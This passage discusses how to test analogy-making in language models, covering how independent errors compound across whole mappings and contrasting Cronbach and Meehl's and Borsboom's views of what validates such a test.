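A model that usually gets single matches right may still fail at most whole mappings. If it gets each of the five matches between argument and war right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Researchers disagree about what it takes to show that a test measures an ability. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, which Freiesleben prefers for language models, the right pattern of results across many tests is enough. The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter requirement, that the ability exist in the model and cause the scores. Showing this for analogy would mean finding the internal process that matches the parts of two situations, disrupting it, and seeing scores fall on all the analogy tests but not on a knowledge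 quiz.
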